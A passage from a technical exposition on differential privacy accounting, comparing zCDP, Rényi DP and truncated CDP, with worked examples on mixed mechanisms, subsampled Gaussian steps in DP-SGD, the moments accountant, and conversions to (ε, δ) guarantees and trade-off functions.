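Mixing mechanisms makes the problem worse, because one mechanism can push the best order up to where another's linear bound is far too high. Suppose an analyst has Gaussian releases with a total ρ of 0.1, which converts to ε = 2.45, and adds one randomized response at ε = 1. The smallest ρ for the pair is 0.1 + 0.462 = 0.562, which converts to ε = 6.14. The single yes/no answer has raised the total ε by 3.7, although its own privacy loss can never exceed 1.

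With the RDP curve, the total is 3.42. The best order is 12.6, where the randomized response contributes 0.97, compared with the 5.8 it would contribute using its zCDP line.

The two-parameter form of zCDP fixes the problem in this example. If the analyst records the randomized response as a flat line with ξ = 1 and the Gaussian releases as a sloped line with ρ = 0.1, the total is 1 + 2.45 = 3.45. But for a hundred runs at ε = 0.1, a flat line gives the basic total of 10, and the sloped line is better. She has to choose a line for each mechanism, and the right choice depends on what else is in the composition. If she stores the curves instead, she can wait until the end to choose.

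In these examples, the loss comes from bounding the curve ε(α) by a line ρα, not from adding the ρ values. The smallest ρ for each mechanism is the peak of the ratio ε(α)/α. This ratio is largest at the lowest orders for randomized response and Laplace noise, and it is constant for Gaussian noise. The peaks therefore coincide, and the three ρ values sum to exactly the smallest ρ of the composition.

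Adding the ρ values loosens the bound further when the mechanisms' ratios peak at different orders. The ratio for the survey mechanism with 1,000 possible answers and ε = 1 peaks at 0.039 near order 13, while a yes/no randomized response with ε = 0.28 has the same maximum at the lowest orders. Adding the two ρ values gives 0.078, but the ratio for the combined pair peaks at 0.058, near order 11.5, so the sum overstates the smallest ρ by 35%.

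For one run of the pair, the RDP total is 1.28, the sum of the pure values. The smallest ρ for the pair converts to 1.85, and the sum of the two mechanisms' ρ values converts to 2.15. Repeating the pair doesn't close this gap, although repetition did so for plain randomized response. After a hundred runs, the RDP total is 18.6 and the summed ρ gives 28.6. The conversion now uses orders between 2 and 3, where the survey mechanism has almost no divergence, but that mechanism's ρ is still set by its divergence at order 13.

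The mixture of randomized response, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise on which Mironov tested his list of 13 orders is a much milder case. Converting it to (ε, δ)-differential privacy shows how it fares under zCDP:

| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 51 | 14 | 4.9 |
| ε from the RDP curve, best order | 0.63 | 2.30 | 8.13 |
| ε from the RDP curve, Mironov's 13 orders | 0.65 | 2.32 | 8.13 |
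| ε from ρ | 0.73 | 2.38 | 8.16 |

Tracking only ρ loosens the privacy bound by 15% for a single round and by less than half a percent after a hundred. Gaussian noise contributes more than half of the total ρ, and the other two mechanisms have pure ε values of only 0.08 and 0.05. This mixture is therefore weak evidence that analysts need more than ρ, which is nearly enough on its own after a few dozen rounds.

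*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder combination of mechanisms, found in AIM, a leading algorithm for generating artificial tables that resemble a private one. AIM repeatedly picks a statistic that its current model reproduces badly and then measures it with Gaussian noise. It picks using the exponential mechanism, which chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's score.

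For any pair of neighbours, the loss of the exponential mechanism lies in some interval of width ν that contains zero. This is a stronger property than a loss between −ν and +ν, and it gives a much smaller ρ, about ν²/8. At ν = 1, Harrison and Manurangsi derived an exact worst-case ρ of 0.123. An analyst who knew only that the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1 would have to use ρ = 0.462.

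Ganev and colleagues compared zCDP with sharper methods on such mixtures at δ = 10⁻⁵. When Gaussian steps used most of the budget, Gaussian differential privacy gave a smaller ε than zCDP. Tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss also gave a smaller ε than zCDP in workloads that fix every mechanism's parameters in advance.

In mostly Gaussian workloads, the RDP curve is nearly straight, so RDP would give almost the same total as zCDP. Both lose tightness there mainly when the analyst converts the moment bound to an (ε, δ) guarantee. The advantage of Gaussian differential privacy in these workloads is therefore not a reason to choose RDP over zCDP.

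zCDP also keeps one advantage over methods that track the whole distribution. AIM sets the budget of later steps after seeing earlier outputs. In that setting, adding up whole loss distributions does not generally give a valid bound. Ganev and colleagues state that, as far as they know, zCDP and Gaussian differential privacy give the tightest general bounds for mixtures of this kind.

### Estimating the gap

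No general theorem describes how much zCDP loses for other kinds of noise. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* poses the open problem of finding a lower bound on the gap ρα − D_α in terms of the number of mechanisms, the split of ρ among them and the shape of the noise. It reports that a language model given the problem returned a bound proportional to the sum of the squared ρ values, with a constant that the model never computed. The paper describes this result as having no scientific content, because the constant contained everything that depends on the noise.

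For the two bounded mechanisms above, the constant is easy to find when ε is small. The curve of randomized response is

D_α = ( log cosh((α − ½)ε) − log cosh(ε/2) )/(α − 1),

and log cosh(t) is about t²/2 − t⁴/12 for small t. Substituting this into the curve and into ρ = ε·tanh(ε/2), the terms in ε² cancel and leave

ρα − D_α ≈ α²(α − 1)ε⁴/12 ≈ α²(α − 1)ρ²/3.

Expanding the Laplace curve the same way gives the same leading term in ε⁴, although the two mechanisms have different curves and ρ values. For a composition of these mechanisms, the gap at order α is therefore about α²(α − 1)/3 times the sum of the squared ρ values. The model's bound had the right form for this case.

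The split affects the gap through the sum of squares. If k equal runs share a fixed total ρ, the sum is ρ²/k, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k. An uneven split makes the sum larger, and a single large mechanism can account for most of it. For 100 runs of randomized response at ε = 0.1 and order 6.8, the formula predicts a gap of 0.22, and the exact gap is 0.20. The formula fails once αε approaches 1, where the curve flattens, and it does not cover noise of other shapes.

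### When the two totals agree

For mechanisms that use the full dataset, the comparison comes down to these conditions:

- **Exact agreement.** All the noise is Gaussian, and the analyst evaluates the RDP total at the best order. With discrete Gaussian noise, agreement is exact at whole-number orders.
- **Agreement within a few percent.** The best order multiplied by the pure ε of each non-Gaussian mechanism is below about ½. The line is then at most about 4% above the curve of a randomized response or a Laplace release. For equal runs, this takes about 8·log(1/δ) of them, which is 110 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 184 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.
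- **Peaks at the same order.** The ratio ε(α)/α is largest at the same order for every mechanism. Otherwise the sum of the ρ values exceeds the smallest ρ of the composition, and repetition does not remove the excess.
- **Exact ρ values.** The analyst uses each mechanism's own smallest ρ. The general value for pure differential privacy is nearly four times too large for an exponential mechanism with ν = 1.

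## Noise added to a random sample of records: why the linear bound fails

The mechanisms compared so far use every record, and for them the zCDP total is rarely more than a few times the RDP total. Private training of machine learning models instead uses a small random sample of the records at each step, over thousands of steps. In the best-known example of such training, RDP gives ε = 1.26 and zCDP gives ε = 432.

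### Training with noisy gradients

A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the data. For each record, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the error on that record changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a random batch of records for each step, which reduces the computation per step.

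Abadi and colleagues made this private with an algorithm now known as DP-SGD. Each step has four parts:

1. Put each record into the batch independently with probability q (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch. If its Euclidean length exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C (clipping).
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
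4. Divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size and move the parameters accordingly.

Two datasets are neighbours here if removing one record from one of them gives the other. Clipping makes C the sensitivity of the sum, so σ is the standard deviation of the noise in units of the sensitivity. If every record took part, one step would satisfy zCDP with ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Abadi and colleagues add noise at every training step, so the analyst can bound the privacy loss of each step separately and then compose the bounds. They rejected the simpler option of adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because there is usually no tight bound on how much one record can change those parameters, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. The composed bound holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure and sees the finished model.

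In 2016, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the method reached 97% accuracy on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it reached 73%, compared with about 80%. These results come from small networks of that time and don't show what private training can do now.

### What sampling does to the privacy loss

At q = 0.01, a given record is used in about 1 step out of 100. If an attacker does not know which steps used it, the output should reveal much less about the record than it would without sampling.

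Write P for the distribution of the noisy sum when the record is in the batch, and Q for its distribution when the record is not. On the dataset without the record, the output always comes from Q. On the dataset with it, the output comes from the mixture (1 − q)Q + qP. If an output y has loss z = log(P(y)/Q(y)) without sampling, its loss with sampling is

log(1 − q + q·e^z).

At q = 0.01 this gives:

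| Loss without sampling | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with sampling | 0.0011 | 0.017 | 0.43 | 3.43 | 15.4 |

Sampling multiplies a small privacy loss by roughly q, but it subtracts only about log(1/q), which is 4.6 here, from a large one. If an output is e²⁰ times more likely when the record is in the batch, it is strong evidence that the record is in the dataset, even after an attacker accounts for the 99% chance that the batch left it out.

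The same formula applies to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. By a theorem in *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022), if a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then running it on a random sample that contains each record with probability at most q satisfies (ε′, qδ)-differential privacy, where ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

Because ρ grows with the square of the loss, one would hope that sampling a fraction q of the records multiplies ρ by q². Steinke gives an example that shows why this is the right target. Suppose an analyst estimates the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise with variance v. One person can change the average by at most 1/n, so ρ = 1/(2n²v). If she averages only a random fraction q of the records and adds the same noise, one person can change the result by at most 1/(qn), and ρ rises to 1/(2q²n²v) before accounting for the sampling. Multiplying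 by q² restores the value for the full dataset. A larger reduction would mean that the analyst gains privacy by ignoring data while adding the same noise to the average.

### The RDP curve of a sampled Gaussian step

The sampled Gaussian mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a sum over a random sample. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduced its analysis to one dimension. Once the other records in the batch are fixed, the extra record, if sampled, shifts the sum by a vector of length at most C. The noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters, and the worst case is length C. In units of C, the comparison is between Q, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and a mixture of Q and P, where P is normal with mean 1 and the same variance.

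They also proved that the divergence is never smaller when the true dataset contains the record than when it lacks it, so one calculation covers both directions. At every whole-number order α,

exp((α − 1)·D_α) = Σ binom(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α − k) · q^k · exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α and binom(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of α. The formula comes from expanding the power (1 − q + q·P/Q)^α and averaging each term under Q.

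Without the exponential factors, the terms would sum to 1 and the divergence would be 0. The factors are 1 for k = 0 and k = 1, so the divergence comes from the terms with k ≥ 2. At low orders nearly all of it comes from k = 2, whose factor adds about ½α(α − 1)·q²/σ² to the sum. Dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α ≈ q²α/(2σ²),

which is q² times the line for Gaussian noise without sampling. In this range, sampling helps as much as one could hope.

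At high orders the last term, k = α, takes over. It equals q^α · exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)). The power q^α shrinks exponentially in α, but the other factor grows like the exponential of α². The two balance when

α = 1 + 2σ²·log(1/q).

With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the values that Abadi and colleagues used in their main example, this happens near order 148. The exact curve there looks like this:

| Order α | 2 | 20 | 128 | 147 | 150 | 160 | 200 | 1,000 |
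|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence without sampling | 0.063 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| Divergence with sampling | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.061 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 26.6 |
| Sampled divergence divided by α | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0023 | 0.0081 | 0.027 |

Up to order 147, the curve is close to a straight line with a tiny slope. It rises a hundredfold between orders 147 and 150, then climbs towards the unsampled line. At order 1,000 it is only 4.6 below that line.

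### Why zCDP gains nothing

The smallest valid ρ is the largest value of D_α/α over all orders, and the last row of the table is still rising at order 1,000. A short argument from Steinke gives its limit. The ratio 1 − q + q·P/Q is always at least q·P/Q. Raising both to the power α and averaging under Q gives

exp((α − 1)·D_α(sampled)) ≥ q^α · exp((α − 1)·D_α(unsampled)).

The unsampled divergence is α/(2σ²), so after taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1,

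D_α(sampled) ≥ α/(2σ²) − (α/(α − 1))·log(1/q).

Dividing by α leaves

D_α(sampled)/α ≥ 1/(2σ²) − log(1/q)/(α − 1).

As α grows, the last term vanishes and the right-hand side tends to 1/(2σ²). The linear bound therefore requires ρ ≥ 1/(2σ²), however small q is. The two-parameter bound ξ + ρα requires the same, because after dividing by α, the term ξ/α vanishes as α grows.

A sampled Gaussian step still satisfies zCDP with the same ρ as the unsampled step. By convexity, the average of (1 − q + q·P/Q)^α is at most 1 − q plus q times the average of (P/Q)^α, which is at most the unsampled moment. Mironov and colleagues write that the mechanism "does not satisfy zCDP", which is true only in the sense that sampling does not improve the zCDP guarantee.

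The orders that cause this are far higher than the ones that matter for the final ε. In the example with 10,000 steps, the best order for the conversion is 20, where D_α/α is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The linear bound uses 0.03125, nearly ten thousand times as much, because it has to cover orders in the thousands and beyond.

The failure depends on the privacy loss being unbounded, as it is for Gaussian noise. If the loss never exceeds ε, the unsampled divergence levels off as α grows, so D_α/α tends to zero. The lower bound then doesn't constrain ρ at high orders, and sampling does lower ρ. For example, Laplace noise or randomized response with ε = 1 satisfies pure differential privacy with ε′ = 0.017 after sampling at q = 0.01. The rule ρ = ½ε² then gives ρ = 0.00015, compared with 0.5 without sampling.

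### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues did not use a linear bound. Their moments accountant records the log moment log E[exp(λZ)] of the privacy loss Z at a list of values of λ, and it works in four steps:

1. For one training step, compute the log moment at each λ from 1 to 32, in both directions between the neighbouring datasets, and keep the larger value. They did this by numerical integration.
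2. Add up the log moments over all training steps, separately for each λ.
3. For the chosen δ, compute (total log moment + log(1/δ))/λ at each λ.
4. Report the smallest result as ε.

The third step is the Markov bound that the basic conversion for RDP also uses. For the example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact formula above gives these totals at orders α = λ + 1:

| Order α | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 128 | 150 |
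|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log moment of all 10,000 steps | 0.064 | 0.65 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 573 | 90,600 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 11.6 | 3.04 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 4.60 | 608 |

The best order is 20, which gives ε = 1.26, the value Abadi and colleagues reported. The steep part of the curve doesn't weaken this bound, because the analyst can ignore any order that gives a poor one.

They compared this with the best earlier method, which finds an (ε, δ) pair for each noisy step, amplifies it with the sampling theorem, and then applies the strong (or advanced) composition theorem. The last row of the next table gives the zCDP totals. Over 10,000 steps, ρ = 0.03125 per step adds up to 312.5, which converts to ε = 312.5 + 2√(312.5 · 11.51) = 432.

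| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moments accountant (reported) | 1.26 | 2.55 |
| Amplification and strong composition (reported) | 9.34 | 24.22 |
| zCDP, with no credit for sampling | 432 | 1,490 |

With ε = 432, the guarantee would let an output multiply an attacker's odds by e⁴³², which is no protection. The moments accountant's ε only doubles when the number of steps quadruples. This fits a theorem in the same paper, which says that the total ε over T steps grows in proportion to q√T, as long as ε does not get too large.

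Abadi and colleagues found that λ up to 32 was enough for their settings, but it would not be enough for a run of only 100 steps with the same q and σ. The best order in that range, 33 (λ = 32), gives ε = 0.37, while order 146, just before the steep rise, gives ε = 0.13.

Without sampling, the accountant has no such advantage over zCDP. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) applied it to T queries that each satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 2γ, and obtained a total of

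4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T·log(1/δ)).

Bun and Steinke's rule ρ = ½ε² gives 2γ² per query, which converts to the same expression with 2Tγ² in place of 4Tγ².

### From an accounting method to a definition

The Rényi divergence is a rescaled log moment, so adding log moments at each λ is the same as adding RDP bounds at each order. In 2019, Mironov and colleagues restated the accountant in these terms and extended the exact calculation to fractional orders by replacing the finite sum with two convergent series. The TensorFlow Privacy library includes an open-source implementation.

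The moments accountant's bound was originally a tool for analysing one algorithm. Because RDP is a definition, an analyst can also add the curve of an unrelated release, such as a published table, to the curve of a training run.

*Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (2018) derived bounds for samples of a fixed size drawn without replacement, and applied them to Laplace noise and randomized response as well as Gaussian noise. In its experiments with many rounds of the sampled Gaussian mechanism, the privacy parameters were an order of magnitude smaller than those obtained by amplifying (ε, δ) guarantees and then composing them. Fixed batches matter in practice because compiled training code needs batches of a fixed size, while Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, as Ganesh (2025) points out in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson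 Sampling*.

For Poisson sampling, Steinke gives an exact rule that works for any mechanism. It replaces exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)) in the formula for the sampled Gaussian curve with exp((k − 1)·ε(k)), where ε(k) is the mechanism's RDP bound at order k without sampling. The rule uses the bounds at all whole-number orders from 2 up to α, which is another reason to keep the whole curve. An analyst who kept only the bound at order α would have to use that larger value in every term, which would make the result looser.

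Simple formulas for the low-order part of the curve also exist, at some cost in accuracy. Mironov and colleagues proved that the divergence is at most

2q²α/σ²

when q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4 and the order is not too high. This is four times the low-order approximation. In the running example the formula holds up to about order 14 and gives ε = 2.52, twice the exact result. Steinke's version covers every mechanism that satisfies ρ-zCDP for ρ ≤ 1 and bounds the divergence by 10q²ρα, but only below order 1 + q^(−1/4), or below log(1/q)/(4ρ) if that is smaller. At q = 0.01 the first limit is 4.2. The theorem also requires the limit to be at least a certain size, 4.5 in this example, so it does not apply here.

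### Truncated concentrated differential privacy

The curve of a sampled Gaussian step is nearly straight up to a certain order and only then breaks away. Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018), in *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP*, built a definition around this shape. The linear bound has to hold only up to a highest order, an idea that Bun and Steinke had left unexplored. A mechanism satisfies (ρ, ω)-truncated concentrated differential privacy, or (ρ, ω)-tCDP, if

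D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ρα for all neighbouring x and x′ and every order α between 1 and ω.

This is ρ-zCDP when ω = ∞, and a smaller ω gives a weaker guarantee. When mechanisms are composed, their ρ's add, and the combined guarantee has the smallest ω among them.

The tail of the privacy loss is like that of a normal distribution up to 2ρ(ω − 1) above ρ, and beyond that point it falls only exponentially. The conversion to (ε, δ)-differential privacy changes form at a matching point. When log(1/δ) ≤ (ω − 1)²ρ, the zCDP formula still applies, because the best order lies below ω. For smaller δ, the analyst has to use order ω itself and gets

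ε = ρω + log(1/δ)/(ω − 1).

The sampling theorem is for a batch of fixed size that makes up a fraction s of the records, with neighbouring datasets that differ in the value of one record. It has four conditions:

- Both ρ and s are at most 0.1.
- log(1/s) is at least 3ρ(2 + log₂(1/ρ)).
- The mechanism satisfies (ρ, ω′)-tCDP without sampling, for some ω′ ≥ log(1/s)/(2ρ).
- log(1/s)/(2ρ) is at least 3.

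The sampled mechanism then satisfies (13s²ρ, ω)-tCDP with

ω = log(1/s)/(4ρ).

So sampling multiplies ρ by s², as hoped, up to a constant factor. The proof does not rely on Gaussian noise, so the theorem covers any mechanism that meets its conditions.

Bun and colleagues proved that both parameters are optimal up to constants. At order 2 the sampled Gaussian divergence is at least 2s²ρ, so the constant 13 cannot be reduced below 1. The lower bound from the zCDP proof shows that ω cannot grow faster than log(1/s)/ρ, because the divergence exceeds the linear bound by that order.

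To apply the theorem to the running example, suppose σ = 4 means that the noise's standard deviation is four times the largest change that replacing one record can cause. In DP-SGD that change can be as large as 2C, so this takes twice the noise that Abadi and colleagues added. Then ρ = 0.03125, the theorem's conditions hold, and each step satisfies (4.1 × 10⁻⁵, 36.8)-tCDP. Over 10,000 steps the first parameter adds up to 0.406, and ω stays at 36.8. The conversion gives its smallest ε, 4.73, at order 6.3, which is well below ω.

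That is about half the 9.34 from strong composition and almost four times the 1.26 from the moments accountant. Most of the excess comes from the constant 13 in the theorem. An analyst who has the exact curve for Poisson sampling can choose ω = 33 and use the largest value of D_α/α below that order, which is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The total of 0.033 then converts to ε = 1.26, so a linear bound restricted to orders below 33 matches the moments accountant to two decimals for this training run.

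Choosing the order ω where the line stops is like choosing a list of orders. For the short run of 100 steps, ω = 33 gives ε = 0.37 again, and ω must be close to 147 to get near 0.13. But with a higher ω, the line must lie on or above more of the curve. Setting ω = 160 raises the slope from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0023, which makes the bound for the long run useless.

Later theoretical work has used the theorem to simplify hand calculations. For example, *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps* (2021) shows in one line that T sampled steps of its optimization algorithm satisfy (13Tq²ρ, 1/ρ)-tCDP.

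Two alternatives work less well for this purpose. Approximate zCDP also composes easily, but Bun and colleagues note that its behaviour under sampling is "less clear". An RDP bound at order ω alone is looser at the lower orders, which the conversion depends on. For the 10,000 steps above, the bound at order 33 alone gives ε = 1.45.

### Choosing among many options

Truncation also makes some new mechanisms possible. Bun and colleagues study a task in which an analyst has k options, each with a score that one person can change by at most 1, and wants the option with the highest score. She knows that the winner leads the runner-up by at least some gap. The question is how large the gap must be for a private mechanism to pick the winner reliably. Up to constants, the answers are:

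| Definition | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Pure ε-differential privacy | log(k)/ε |
| ρ-zCDP | √(log(k)/ρ) |
| (ρ, ω)-tCDP, for large k | ω·log log k |
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | log(1/δ)/ε |

The improvement from √(log k) to log log k is exponential. Increasing k from a million options to 10¹⁰⁰ multiplies √(log k) by 4.1 and log log k by 2.1. For moderate k there is no gain, because the tCDP requirement is the same as for zCDP once ω is above roughly √(log(k)/ρ).

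One of their mechanisms shows where the logarithms come from. It computes the lead of the top option over the runner-up, halves it, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. It then adds noise. If the sum exceeds a threshold t, which the noise alone exceeds with probability exactly 1/k, the mechanism publishes the top option. Otherwise, it publishes one of the other options at random.

The mechanism is private whether or not neighbouring datasets have the same top option. If they do, the only private information is whether a noisy number passed a threshold, and the noise protects that. If they don't, the two leads add up to at most 2, so both adjusted leads are 0. The mechanism then picks each of the k options with probability 1/k on either dataset, so the output reveals nothing about which dataset it came from.

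The lead has to be large enough to clear t, and t depends on how fast the tail of the noise falls. The noise may exceed t only once in k runs, which puts t near log k for Laplace noise and √(log k) for Gaussian noise. For tCDP, Bun and colleagues use a thinner-tailed noise that they call sinh-normal. They draw a normal variable G and release

A·arsinh(G/A),

where A sets the scale at which the shape changes and arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. Values of G well below A pass through almost unchanged, while larger ones shrink to roughly their logarithm, so t grows like log log k.

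This noise does not satisfy zCDP. Its density falls so steeply in the far tails that shifting the answer by 1 causes an enormous privacy loss there, and the moments become infinite at high orders. Below an order proportional to A, the moments stay under a linear bound, which is all tCDP requires.

The drawback of tCDP is weaker protection for groups. For k people, (ρ, ω)-tCDP implies (k²ρ, ω/k)-tCDP, so the guarantee covers fewer orders as the group grows. For groups larger than ω, the bound on the divergence grows exponentially with the group's size and holds only at orders close to 1.

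Weaker group protection also permits the better accuracy. The lower bound for histograms under zCDP came from its guarantee for a group of n people, and the same argument gives a smaller bound under tCDP. Suppose that ρ = 0.01 and ω = 10, and that, with probability at least one half, every count must be off by less than half the number of records. Then zCDP needs at least 25 records for a million categories and 107 for 10¹⁰⁰ categories, while tCDP needs at least 17 and 43. The mechanism that Bun and colleagues give for histograms, which adds sinh-normal noise to every count, matches the tCDP bound only up to a constant factor.

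## What moment bounds lose when converted to (ε, δ)

Computing ε from ρ involves two approximations. One replaces the RDP curve with a straight line, which loses information when the curve bends. The other replaces the distribution of the privacy loss with bounds on its moments, which loses information even when the curve is straight.

A single randomized response suffers only from the line. Gaussian noise suffers only from the moments, because its curve is already a line.

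### One Gaussian release

For one release of a query with sensitivity 1 and Gaussian noise with σ = 1, ρ is 0.5. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the basic conversion gives ε = 5.30, at order 5.8, whether the analyst starts from the RDP curve or from ρ. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) proved a sharper conversion, which gives 4.73. The exact formula of Balle and Wang gives 4.38.

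The same comparison for other amounts of Gaussian noise, still at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Total ρ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, basic conversion | 0.689 | 2.25 | 5.30 | 20.17 |
| ε, sharper conversion | 0.546 | 1.91 | 4.73 | 19.05 |
| ε, exact | 0.497 | 1.76 | 4.38 | 17.86 |

Repeating a mechanism usually reduces the error from bounding its moments with a straight line, but it reduces the error from converting those moments to (ε, δ) only by raising the total ρ. As ρ rises from 0.01 to 5, the basic conversion's overestimate of the exact ε falls from 39% to 13%, and the sharper conversion's falls from 10% to 7%.

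### Where the sharper conversion gains

The exact δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z)), where Z is the privacy loss, so an output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to δ. The basic conversion counts every output with a loss above ε in full, then bounds the probability of those outputs with Markov's inequality.

In the example, using the exact tail of the loss to choose ε so that Z exceeds it with probability 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 4.76. Counting outputs in full therefore adds about 0.39 to ε, and Markov's inequality adds another 0.53.

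Canonne and colleagues skip the tail probability. For a given order α, they look for the smallest constant c such that

max(0, 1 − e^(ε − z)) ≤ c · exp((α − 1)z) for every z.

Averaging both sides bounds δ by c times the moment. The basic conversion amounts to using c = exp(−(α − 1)ε). With that choice the right-hand side is 1 at z = ε, where the left-hand side is still 0, so there is room to lower c. The two sides first touch at z = ε + log(α/(α − 1)), where the left-hand side equals 1/α. The result is

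δ = exp((α − 1)(ε(α) − ε)) · (1/α)(1 − 1/α)^(α − 1).

Everything after the dot is the improvement. At order 5.4 it is 0.075, so the same ε comes with a δ about 13 times smaller. Solving for ε gives the form that accountants use:

ε′ = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) − log(α)/(α − 1) + log(1 − 1/α).

The first two terms are the basic conversion, and the other two are always negative. Together, the negative terms lower the bound by 0.59 at order 5.4 but by only 0.06 at order 100, so the formula improves most on the basic conversion when the best order is low.

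It also lowers the best order slightly, from 5.8 to 5.4 in the example. For the training run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, it lowers the best order from 20 to 17 and ε from 1.26, the value computed with the moments accountant, to 1.04, without any change to the training.

This formula gives an ε below 4.76, the value from the exact tail, using the moments alone. The moments contain less information than the tail about how often the loss exceeds ε, but the formula uses them to bound the quantity that defines δ.

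### The optimal conversion at one order

In *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020) found the best (ε, δ) guarantee that a single RDP bound can give. They did this by finding the smallest divergence at order α that a mechanism can have when δ is the smallest value for which it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP at a given ε.

Their proof uses a general theorem about pairs of divergences, which lets them restrict the search to mechanisms with only two possible outputs. Suppose one of the two outputs has probability p on the true dataset. For the mechanism to have exactly this δ, that output must have probability (p − δ)·e^(−ε) on the neighbour. Only p is left to choose, and the smallest divergence is

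γ = ε + 1/(α − 1) · log min over p of [ p^α (p − δ)^(1 − α) + (1 − p)^α (e^ε − p + δ)^(1 − α) ],

with p between δ and 1. Any mechanism whose divergence at order α stays below γ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

Dropping the second term in the bracket puts the minimum at p = αδ and gives the formula of Canonne and colleagues. In the Gaussian example, the second term changes ε only in the sixth decimal place. Canonne and colleagues implemented both versions and found very similar results in the range they cared about, but the optimal version was numerically unstable for small δ.

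The second term matters when the divergence is tiny and the order is low. Suppose an analyst knows only that the divergence at order 2 is at most 0.0001, and she wants δ = 10⁻⁴. The simpler formula gives ε = 7.8, which is far too large for two nearly identical distributions, while the optimal conversion gives 0.22.

Asoodeh and colleagues also compared their bound with the basic conversion for up to 1,000 Gaussian releases with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their bound lowers ε by as much as 0.75, which allows about 100 more releases at any fixed ε above 6.

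### Trade-off functions and the limit for a whole curve

An analyst normally knows the divergence at many orders, so using them together might give a tighter (ε, δ) guarantee than the optimal conversion at one order. Describing privacy by an attacker's errors helps settle whether it does.

The attacker sees one output and must decide whether it came from x or from x′. Deciding for x′ when the dataset was x is a type I error, and deciding for x when it was x′ is a type II error. For each type I error rate a, the trade-off function gives the smallest type II error rate that any decision rule can achieve. Guessing without looking at the output gives a type II error rate of 1 − a. The closer the trade-off function is to 1 − a, the better the privacy.

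A trade-off function carries the same information as the full list of (ε, δ) pairs, since each pair corresponds to a straight line that the function cannot go below. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1 and sensitivity 1, an attacker who accepts a 5% type I error rate has a type II error rate of at least 74%.

Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, proved what a whole RDP curve implies about this function. Each order rules out some combinations of errors, and excluding every combination that at least one order rules out gives the best possible bound from the curve alone. For any remaining combination, the proof constructs a two-output mechanism that has exactly those errors and satisfies the RDP bound at every order.

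For the Gaussian example at δ = 10⁻⁵, one such mechanism raises an alarm with probability 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the true dataset and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ on the neighbour, and otherwise stays silent. The privacy loss of an alarm is 4.93. The mechanism's Rényi divergence of order α is below α/2 except near α = 5.4, where the two are equal, so it satisfies 0.5-zCDP up to rounding. Its δ at ε = 4.73 is 10⁻⁵.

So 4.73 is the smallest ε that any conversion can guarantee from ρ = 0.5, or from the entire Gaussian RDP curve. An analyst who knew that the divergence *equals* α/2 at every order could remove the remaining 0.35 and recover 4.38, but an RDP guarantee only bounds the divergence above by α/2, and the alarm mechanism also satisfies that bound.

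Riess and colleagues stress that the best bound also needs the divergences at orders between ½ and 1, which the usual definition of RDP leaves out. These orders matter when the attacker's two error rates are both large. For example, against Gaussian noise with σ = 1, an attacker whose two error rates are equal can get them no lower than 0.309. The orders above 1 guarantee only that the rate is at least 0.260, and adding the lower orders raises this to 0.265. The lower orders have no effect at δ = 10⁻⁵, where an order above 5 determines the bound.

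For randomized response, the converted curve matches the true trade-off function exactly, because the pure guarantee at order ∞ already determines that function.

### From zCDP to Gaussian differential privacy

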